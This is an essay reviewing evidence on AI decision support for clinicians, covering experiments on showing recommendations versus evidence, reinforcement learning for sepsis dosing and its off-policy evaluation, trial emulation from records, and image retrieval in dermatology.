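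The third group gave the most accurate probabilities, though the gain was modest. Its Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, was 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the group with predictions and 0.295 for the other group. The third group took no longer than the others. When the AI was wrong, the third group agreed with its hidden prediction 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for people who saw the prediction. When the AI was right, the third group disagreed with it 24.4% of the time, compared with 17.8% for people who saw the prediction.

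Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI would be wrong on about half of them. In 100 such decisions, people shown predictions would follow wrong advice or reject right advice about 46 times, compared with about 39 times for people shown only evidence. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, those errors would fall to about 23 with predictions and 27 with evidence alone, so showing predictions would be better. The two designs would do equally well if the AI were right about 76% of the time. That exact figure means little, because people would probably rely more on a better system, but a test in which the AI is wrong half the time clearly favours a design that makes people follow it less.

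Evidence shown without a recommendation can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined how much evidence people require before they say yes. In the study, 290 lay participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present in each set. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time. One group worked without AI, and a second saw only the AI's recommendation. A third saw the recommendation and an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and a fourth got the recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

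The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the threshold for saying yes. With H for the share of real themes that a person detects and F for the share of false ones that the person accepts,

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means that the person demands more evidence.

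Suppose two doctors each assess 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without. The first detects 60 of the sepsis cases and raises 10 false alarms. The second detects 90 and raises 40 false alarms. Both are right about 150 of the 200 patients, and both have a d′ of about 1.5, but *c* is about 0.5 for the first doctor and −0.5 for the second. Accuracy alone would not show that the first doctor misses more cases and the second raises more false alarms.

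Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds than the group without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34, and the group that also got explanations had the largest drop. The group that saw only evidence had a threshold 0.09 lower, which could be chance. This group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds.

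"Hidden bias" is a harsh name for this shift. Without AI, the threshold was about 1.16, so people demanded a lot of evidence. The best threshold is zero if the two kinds of error are equally bad and half the themes are real, and recommendations moved people towards zero. Benk and Miller are thinking of forensic analysts, for whom a lower threshold means more false accusations, but a doctor who tends to miss sepsis might benefit from the same shift. The thresholds of the recommendation-only and evidence-only groups differed by only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate.

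The fourth group's result matters more for outcome forecasts. Its members could explore other interpretations, but their thresholds still fell by 0.21. Showing forecasts for the other treatments next to a recommended dose may therefore do little to weaken the recommendation's influence.

The one experiment with clinicians was more favorable to recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians judge 12 simulated cases based on injured children. Participants listened to a recorded description of each case and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display listed the findings as they were reported and marked abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave risk estimates and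 recommendations at the end, and 75% of the recommendations were correct.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and recommendations vs no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Findings alone vs no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Findings and recommendations vs findings alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations works better than showing findings alone. It also only partly tests evaluative AI, because the display organised the findings but didn't set out the case for and against each treatment.

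It isn't clear that the recommendations themselves caused the improvement. In about a third of the decisions, participants had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations. One emergency physician found conflicting advice useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. With recommendations available, participants' final answers were right 64% to 68% of the time, less often than if they had followed every recommendation.

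In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) observed what clinicians ask for when using a system with real patients. For 18 months, they followed the developers of a Norwegian system that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it with nine infants.

The developers expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked. At first they showed only the prediction. The predicted risk for the second infant was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers also noticed that when the clinicians disagreed, they replayed a few seconds of video until they agreed. The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts and judge for themselves.

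The model and the clinicians first seriously disagreed over the eighth infant. The model estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them watched the video again and assessed the baby's movements further, which did not go well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

This is good evidence that clinicians want to test a prediction against their own judgement. It is weaker evidence about leaving out the recommendation, because the clinicians always saw the predicted risk. They saw it only after deciding on further treatment, which protected the infants but meant the study could not measure whether the system improved those decisions.

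### Relying on validation instead

Other critics think the explanations themselves do harm. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises an argument by Babic and colleagues that an explanation added afterwards reveals little about a model's actual logic. The opaque model still produces the output, but users get a false impression of understanding it, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

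Critics found an early example of a flawed explanation in heat maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a comparison on chest X-rays found that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease. When a heat map highlights the wrong place, a doctor can't tell whether the model relied on that area or the map misrepresents the model.

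In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argued that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. On this view, a hospital should trust a system because it has performed well in careful tests, preferably including a trial that compares it with current practice.

Doctors already use many treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent it from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

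However, a model must be validated for its intended use. One well-known model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital could safely use the model to predict deaths under its existing practice, but using it to decide who could go home would endanger asthma patients. Critics of black-box models cite this case as a reason to demand models that people can inspect. Supporters of validation reply that the hospital should test a model on the decision it will support.

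A trial also suits treatment advice well, because nobody has to know the correct dose for each patient. Researchers can randomly assign hospitals to work with or without the system and compare how many patients survive. The comparison includes how clinicians use the advice, so an accurate system that doctors ignore or misuse would show little benefit.

The usual reply is that a clinician can't tell from average performance whether a particular patient is an exception. Miller points out that a system's accuracy figure is the same for every decision. Suppose a dosing system saves a net 30 lives per 1,000 patients. It might save 40 among the 900 with healthy hearts and cause 10 deaths among the 100 with heart failure. A doctor treating someone with heart failure would do harm by trusting the average. A large trial could reveal this exception, but no trial can examine every combination of illnesses.

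Fok and Weld make the related point that a doctor who defers to an AI because of its record can match it but never beat it. To do better, she has to recognise when it is likely to fail, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also answers critics who doubt that explanation methods are reliable enough for medical guidelines and standards.

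The existence of exceptions doesn't show that explanations identify them. A chart of the most influential variables would look much the same whether the system's dose will harm or help a heart-failure patient. Fok and Weld also accept that deferring to an AI can be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. No sepsis system is known to be that accurate, because nobody can say how often its doses are correct.

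Well-calibrated confidence estimates resolve part of the disagreement, since they vary from patient to patient and developers can still validate them. A doctor who is warned that few similar patients received the recommended dose can see that the system's average record may not apply. Clinicians may not look for the record itself. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their display, only three wanted it to include the model's performance, while 15 wanted the patient's own probability of needing the treatment. Regulators and hospitals can still require validation before any doctor sees the display.

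### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper its author wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, argues that researchers should design and judge explanations according to the decision they are meant to support. Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

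A doctor needs some way to tell whether a particular answer is right, and a description of the model's reasoning rarely provides one. A doctor who notices that the model had a bad reason still has to work out the answer from scratch, because the model's answer may be right anyway. Fok and Weld judge an explanation by whether it makes an answer easier to verify than to find.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. If it draws a path, a person can trace it in seconds without searching the whole maze. But if the path runs into a wall, there may still be another way through. For a harder question, such as which of three exits is closest, they predict that drawing one path would not help much but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. This supports Miller's proposal to show something about every option.

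If checking is easy, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can always recognise a correct answer from the AI, the pair is right in

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

of cases. It doesn't matter whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer. Retrieved cases could therefore be useful even if the model never consulted them, provided that they help the doctor check the advice.

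In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did the pair beat both human and AI? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

One of the three results in the middle row comes from an experiment that showed people an image's nearest neighbours. The people and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the neighbours may have added nothing.

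The pattern is less conclusive than it looks. The studies' results were already published when Fok and Weld classified the explanations. All five successes involve mazes or factual questions and most of the other studies don't, so the difference in results may come from the tasks rather than the explanations. The table counts the only medical result, Sivaraman's sepsis experiment, as a failure, but that experiment could not have shown a success because it had no correct doses to score participants against.

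Later experiments suggest that people can benefit from information that doesn't let them verify an answer. Participants in Le's study could not confirm a house's price from the evidence, yet they gave better probabilities than people who saw a prediction. The clinicians in Mastrianni's study had no quick way to prove that a child needed blood, but they were right about 10 percentage points more often with AI findings and recommendations than without AI. Neither result refutes Fok and Weld, since the clinicians remained less accurate than the AI's recommendations and Le's team didn't compare its participants with the AI alone. But a hospital would welcome a 10-point improvement, and Fok and Weld accept that AI help can be useful without meeting their standard.

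They also describe verification as a matter of degree. The cerebral palsy graph, for example, let clinicians replay five seconds of video instead of three minutes, though it didn't prove that a prediction was right.

### What a doctor can check in a forecast or a past case

A correct treatment decision can still end badly. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two identical loan applicants who receive the same favourable prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. It makes no sense to say the bank should have trusted the prediction for only one of them. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right when the decision was made. For Ruth Silva, this means asking whether more vasopressor gave her the best chance given the information available, which her later survival or death would not settle.

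An outcome forecast doesn't let a doctor verify in advance that a recommendation is right. Comparing forecasts for two treatments may seem like comparing the paths to a maze's three exits, but a person can trace those paths before choosing, while the doctor can test a forecast only after giving the treatment. Beforehand, she can check the inputs, such as whether the system has the latest blood pressure reading, and whether the predicted effect is plausible. These checks can reveal errors, but a forecast that passes them may still be wrong.

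Short-term forecasts come closer to passing the test, because doctors can treat sepsis in small steps. Ruth Silva's doctor could give her a little fluid and compare her blood pressure half an hour later with the forecast. If her blood pressure hasn't risen as predicted, the doctor has a reason to doubt the system before deciding on the next dose. The doctor can't check a forecast of survival at 90 days in time to adjust the treatment.

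The doctor can check much more before deciding if she has a retrieved case. She can open the record and see whether the past patient was as ill as Ruth Silva, how much fluid that patient received and what happened next. But she can't tell from the record whether the fluid caused the outcome, and reading more cases won't remove the confounding.

Diagnosis is different, because a retrieved image can come with a biopsy result. The doctor then has to judge only whether the patient's lesion shares the relevant features of the one in the image.

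## Can past records show what an untried treatment would have done?

Outcome forecasts and lists of similar cases both rely on past patients. They can guide the choice between fluid and vasopressor for Ruth Silva only if the outcomes of patients who got one treatment show what would have happened to the other patients under that treatment.

Researchers have good reason to rely on records, because trials can't cover every dose and every combination of illnesses, and hospitals already hold the results of a huge number of treatment decisions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) call such records a gold mine and compare ignoring them to telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues. Most of their paper, however, is about how sepsis records can lead to treatment advice that is plainly wrong.

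### Severity that the record leaves out

Severity can confound sepsis records just as it does in the 200-patient example. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of early fluid, which can look harmful because severely ill patients get it sooner and still do worse than others. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that the same error can make "never treating" look like a good policy.

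An intensive care record contains dozens of measurements that reflect severity, and adjusting for them removes much of this confounding. But doctors also respond to things that aren't in the record, such as how a patient looks or their own feeling that she is getting worse. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as "rarely true".

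Developers can also lose information that the record does contain. A system that sorts patients into states treats everyone in a state as equally ill. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, computed the best treatment for each, and then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time, and only 14% when they used 200 groups. The patient records were the same each time, so most of the recommendations depended on the random starting points.

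Analysts can't measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Among the severe cases in the 200-patient example, 40% of the 80 treated patients and 50% of the 20 untreated ones died. Suppose doctors tended to withhold the drug from patients who looked close to death, and that these patients had a 76% risk of dying with or without it, compared with 36% for the others. If 8 of the treated and 7 of the untreated patients looked that way, the expected death rates are

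treated: 0.10 × 76% + 0.90 × 36% = 40%

untreated: 0.35 × 76% + 0.65 × 36% = 50%

The drug does nothing in this scenario, yet the death rates are the same as before. If the untreated group had more than 7 such patients, the same death rates would mean the drug does harm.

A common summary is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, then

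E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is 50/40 = 1.25, so E is about 1.8. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it raised the risk of death about 1.8-fold and was about 1.8 times as common among untreated patients. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

Whether 1.8 is reassuring depends on what else influences the doctors. In the same example, severe disease was four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it raised the untreated risk of death from 15% to 50%. A hidden factor about half as strong as severity would be enough to erase the drug's benefit. If smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, E is about 19, and a hidden factor that strong is hard to imagine. Reasonable treatments for sepsis seldom differ nearly that much in their effects. The calculation can't show whether a hidden factor exists,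 so someone who knows why doctors withheld the drug has to judge that.

### Options that similar patients rarely received

Even complete records can't show what a treatment would have done if nobody tried it. Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement learning method to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, and the method tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included no equally sick patients who went untreated, so nothing contradicted the program's estimate that doing less might work better.

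The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by dropping rare transitions. Komorowski and colleagues report that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An average state contains about 260 four-hour steps from the training data, so 5% is only 13 steps. An estimate of 90-day survival that starts from 13 steps is very uncertain, even if doctors had recorded everything that influenced their decisions.

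Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to consider only treatments that doctors chose often enough to evaluate. Developers who follow this advice give up on finding new therapies in old records, but their systems could still identify the best of the treatments doctors already choose. That would be useful for conditions like sepsis, where treatment varies widely.

### Practice that changes between hospitals and years

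Suppose a hospital starts vasopressors only after fluid has failed, and 40 of every 100 patients on vasopressors die. It then switches to starting them earlier, which adds 100 milder patients, 15 of whom die. The death rate on vasopressors falls to 55 in 200, or 27.5%. The drug works as before, but a model trained on the old records will overestimate the risk of death for patients on vasopressors unless its other inputs separate the mild cases from the severe ones.

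The same thing can happen when a model moves to another hospital or department. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the AI Clinician, which was trained on intensive care records, could be useful in emergency departments, where staff make important early decisions about sepsis. According to a summary in *Beyond Prediction* (2025), fewer than 1% of the emergency patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. For almost all the emergency patients, the system would have had to fill in missing measurements before it could assign them a state.

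### Off-policy evaluation

Before a system advises on real patients, its developers want to know whether its policy, the treatment it would choose in each situation, would lead to better outcomes than the doctors' choices. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the records of patients whom doctors treated without the system's advice.

The usual method, importance sampling, looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have done. For N patients, the estimated value of the system's policy is

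V = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Rₙ

where wₙ = Π [P(system chooses aₜ) / P(doctors choose aₜ)]

Rₙ is patient *n*'s reward, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. The product runs over the patient's time steps, and aₜ is the treatment given at step *t*. A patient counts for more if doctors rarely choose the treatment she received but the system often would. If the system recommends exactly one dose at each step, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the calculation.

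If doctors chose the recommended dose with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps, the chance that a patient's treatment matched the recommendations at every step would be 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.8 million. The Boston data behind the AI Clinician have 17,083 admissions. If one of those patients matched and survived, that patient's weight would be 9.8 million and the estimated value would be about 57,000, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Even if doctors agreed with the system 80% of the time at each step, only 11% of patients would match at all ten.

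Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100. But if only one patient matches, the estimate is 100 if that patient lived and −100 if she died. Readers of such a study therefore need to know the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients who determine the result.

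The number of past patients whose treatment matches a policy can be very small. Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 counted toward the evaluation. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a longer stay gives doctors more chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274, and states that these are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

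The patients who match can also be unusually healthy. In one of Gottesman's comparisons, never giving fluid or vasopressor seemed to outperform every other policy, including the doctors' own. The estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, most of whom had never needed either.

Developers can avoid matching by simulating patients with a model learned from the records, but this introduces its own bias. One such estimate gave the learned policy a value of about 70, when a value of about 50 already meant that nobody would die. A better remedy is to evaluate policies that allow several treatments in each state, or that stay close to what doctors do. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most informative about small changes to current practice. It also assumes no unmeasured confounding, because it uses only recorded information to calculate how likely doctors were to choose each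 treatment.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9. Ignoring the discount factor, these values correspond to survival of about 92% and 78%, so the system would prevent nearly two thirds of deaths. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

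A benefit that large is hard to believe. The AI Clinician differs from doctors mainly in favouring vasopressors over fluid, and in the 2026 trial, early vasopressors did not increase days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested one general strategy rather than doses chosen for each patient, but choosing doses this way would have to be extraordinarily effective to account for the difference.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original paper's results, giving no patient any drug usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They attributed this to the evaluation method. Very sick patients who die despite good care lower the doctors' score, but they don't affect the AI's score if it would have treated them differently. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version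 of the system from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. It was predicted to reduce mortality from 40% to about 30%. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues rightly objected that neither a different model trained on different patients nor one hand-picked case shows anything about the AI Clinician. They also argued that the evaluation method scores a no-drug policy on the healthiest patients only, and that the AI Clinician can't benefit from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This argument is less convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a no-drug policy, but in making it they concede that the method can score two policies on different kinds of patients. The patients who matched the AI's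 vasopressor doses may still have been the milder cases within each state.

Jeter's group had also asked for evidence that the table of transitions fits the data. The developers replied with 2.5 million simulated patient courses under the doctors' policy, in which 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. The match is close, but it tests only the treatments doctors chose, so the table could still be wrong about what a different dose would do, even if it matched average mortality perfectly.

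Jeter and colleagues also wanted the system to learn from short-term results such as blood pressure, not just from survival. The developers answered that treatments which improve such measures have sometimes worsened survival in trials, which is a good reason to reward survival. The critics had a stronger case against the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers with a vasopressor within the same four hours, the record for that step may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor dose. The system could then learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. The developers accepted that four hours is coarse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a more recent study with simulated diabetes patients, found that grouping records into time windows can reverse cause and effect in this way and hide episodes of high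 or low blood sugar.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is very weak evidence that the advice is good. Gottesman and colleagues graphed mortality against the difference between the actual dose and the policy's dose for a learned policy, a random one and one that never treats. In all three graphs, mortality was lowest where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the graphs were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Because any policy recommends mostly small doses, patients who got much more than it advised were usually sicker and more likely to die.

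Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote both that paper and the 2019 guidelines. The guidelines advise readers of any such study to ask whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the system will behave as intended in future. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice.

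A later re-analysis, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), looked at safety instead of survival. It defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of them. This is reassuring about extreme doses, but it doesn't show that more patients would live.

The developers have also begun testing the system on current patients. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, they first showed off-duty doctors its advice on batches of patient data, then planned to run it at the bedside in four London intensive care units. The bedside study would record whether the system worked reliably and whether doctors agreed with its doses. They aimed to run a randomised trial of patient outcomes later. Another copy of the registry entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists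 the bedside study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

### What simulated patients leave untested

Researchers often test forecasting and evaluation methods on simulated patients because a simulator can provide the right answer, which hospital records can't. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presents a method for dealing with hidden confounders, uses a sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and may have diabetes. At every step the patient can be on or off antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator, which makes eight possible treatments. The researchers generated 10,000 patient courses under one policy, used them to estimate the value of another, and repeated this 50 times. They could then compare the estimates with the second policy's true value, −2.275.

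A method that fails this test should not be trusted. But the researchers also decide how often each simulated treatment occurs, so they can include as many examples of each one as they like. Even if a method passes, someone still has to show that its assumptions hold in a real intensive care unit, where hundreds of things affect a patient and nurses may record a drug an hour after giving it.

### How well studies of records reproduce randomised trials

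Where a randomised trial exists, researchers can check whether past records give the same result. In a target trial emulation, they write down the trial's rules, select past patients who would have qualified, and adjust for differences between those who got each treatment. The RCT-DUPLICATE project (2023) did this for 32 drug trials using three US insurance claims databases. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE's. Both studies report the correlation between trial and emulation results, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

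| Comparisons | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closest to the trial's design | 16 | 0.93 |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 |
| 2026 review, closest to the trial's design | 62 | 0.83 |

Across the 106 comparisons, the records did not consistently make treatments look better or worse than the trials did. When the researchers could copy a trial's design closely, they usually got a similar result. Individual results were less dependable. The estimate from records fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 69% of comparisons, and the two agreed fully on statistical significance in only half. *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that 9 of 21 cancer emulations met both criteria.

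The successes also come from favourable conditions. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* describes how RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials whose patients, treatments and main outcomes were identifiable in claims data. The project picked out the 16 closest matches only in a later, exploratory analysis. One feature linked to disagreement was treatment that began in hospital, which claims data don't record. Intensive care records include those treatments, so studies using them might agree with trials more often, but only 2 of the 106 comparisons in the 2026 review came from intensive care.

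Hindsight may also have helped, because every emulation in the review came after its trial's results were published, so the researchers could have known what answer to expect. The review cites an older analysis of 16 comparisons in which studies of routine records appeared before the trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effect on mortality, though many older studies also had weaker designs. A fairer test is to finish the emulation before the trial reports its results. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* came closer to this by fixing its measures of agreement in advance and comparing its estimate with a new trial once the results were available.

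Even a perfect score would not fully support a forecast for Ruth Silva. Most emulations compare one drug with another, or with none, and estimate the average effect over a large group. Her doctor needs to know how a dose that may change every few hours would affect patients very like her.

### What would settle the matter for a given tool

The most direct test of a tool is to assign patients or hospitals at random to care with or without it and compare outcomes. Researchers can also randomise the treatment strategy that the tool recommends. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to work out when patients with septic shock should start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add to norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the model recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about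 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had started it at 0.37.

According to *ABC'S of AI*, the estimated survival benefit was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The VASSPR trial, whose plan appears in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, randomises 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to start vasopressin at either a low norepinephrine dose (0.1) or a high one (0.4). The trial can show whether starting early is better in general, but not whether OVISS picks the right moment for each patient.

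A randomized trial can test individual forecasts if the system records them before anyone knows which treatment each patient will get. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to early vasopressors or more fluid, and the system forecasts each patient's risk of death under both. The forecasts favor vasopressors for 500 of them, and by chance 250 of those get each treatment. If 50 die on vasopressors (20%) and 70 on fluid (28%), the results match the expected benefit. The comparison is fair because random assignment balances even unrecorded differences in severity. If the system can identify who benefits, the other 500 patients should show no such advantage. The developers can also check calibration by comparing the forecast risks under each treatment with the deaths in the group that received it.

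This test needs many patients. With 250 in each group, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The test also covers only the treatments in the trial, so a comparison of two strategies would leave most of the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations untested. But it adds little expense to a trial that is going ahead anyway, and it can show that a forecast is wrong before any doctor acts on it.

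## Do similar cases improve diagnosis?

Any benefit from showing clinicians similar past cases should be easier to detect in diagnosis than in treatment. Researchers can give clinicians cases with known answers, let them look at similar past cases, and count how often their diagnoses are correct. Confounding also matters much less, because the biopsy result attached to a retrieved image doesn't depend on how doctors then treated the patient.

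### Probabilities helped and pictures did not

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) describes an online experiment that Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler led with 302 participants from 41 countries. Most participants were dermatologists (169) or dermatology residents (77), and 38 were general practitioners. They worked through batches of 28 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, with four examples of each of seven diagnoses. For each photograph, a participant chose a diagnosis, then saw one of four kinds of help and could change the answer. The experiment produced 13,428 ratings.

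Three of the four kinds of help came from the same neural network. One display showed the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and another showed only its probability that the lesion was malignant. The retrieval display showed, for each diagnosis, the four most similar images from an archive of labelled photographs, 28 small pictures in all. The fourth kind showed the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

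Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the seven probabilities, a gain of 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). The retrieved images did not improve it. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the retrieved images, 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no help. They enlarged few of the images, and fewer as they went on.

Since the same network produced both displays, its quality can't explain the difference. With the retrieval display, participants had to compare the lesion with all those pictures, possibly on a phone, and decide which group it belonged to. The malignancy probability didn't help either, probably because it doesn't identify which of the three malignant or four benign diagnoses is correct. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of help should suit the question. They suggest that another retrieval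 design may still work, perhaps one that lets users refine the search, as SMILY does.

Even the successful display mostly brought people up to the network's level. The network recognised 77.7% of lesions, averaged over the seven diagnoses, and the average participant who saw its probabilities scored 77.0%. The least experienced participants gained the most, while experts who were already confident in their diagnosis gained nothing.

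The probabilities could also do harm. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of them so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. A median gain in accuracy of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and the change affected participants at every level of experience. The researchers didn't repeat this test with retrieved images. Images chosen by a faulty network might have done less harm, because people mostly ignored the images, or they might have been just as misleading.

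The correct diagnoses in this experiment were unusually clear. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis for about half of the available test images (786 of 1,511). For most of the rest, the lesion had stayed unchanged for more than 18 months or experts had agreed that the case was obvious. The researchers excluded controversial cases with ambiguous laboratory reports, which are probably the ones where a doctor would most like to see similar cases.

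### Studies in which readers improved

A smaller experiment with the same archive of skin images had a very different result. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues tested one experienced dermatologist and eight residents in Zurich (*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, 2023). Each diagnosed 100 images without help. A day later they diagnosed the same images again, turned upside down and shown next to the six most similar labelled images. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine improved. They corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 right ones to wrong ones. They missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21, and wrongly diagnosed melanoma 81 times, down from 171.

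The "saliency" in the title refers to heat maps. Gassner and colleagues used them to train the search, which raised the share of closest images with the right diagnosis from 77% to 84%. The readers never saw the maps, so the experiment isn't evidence that heat maps help clinicians.

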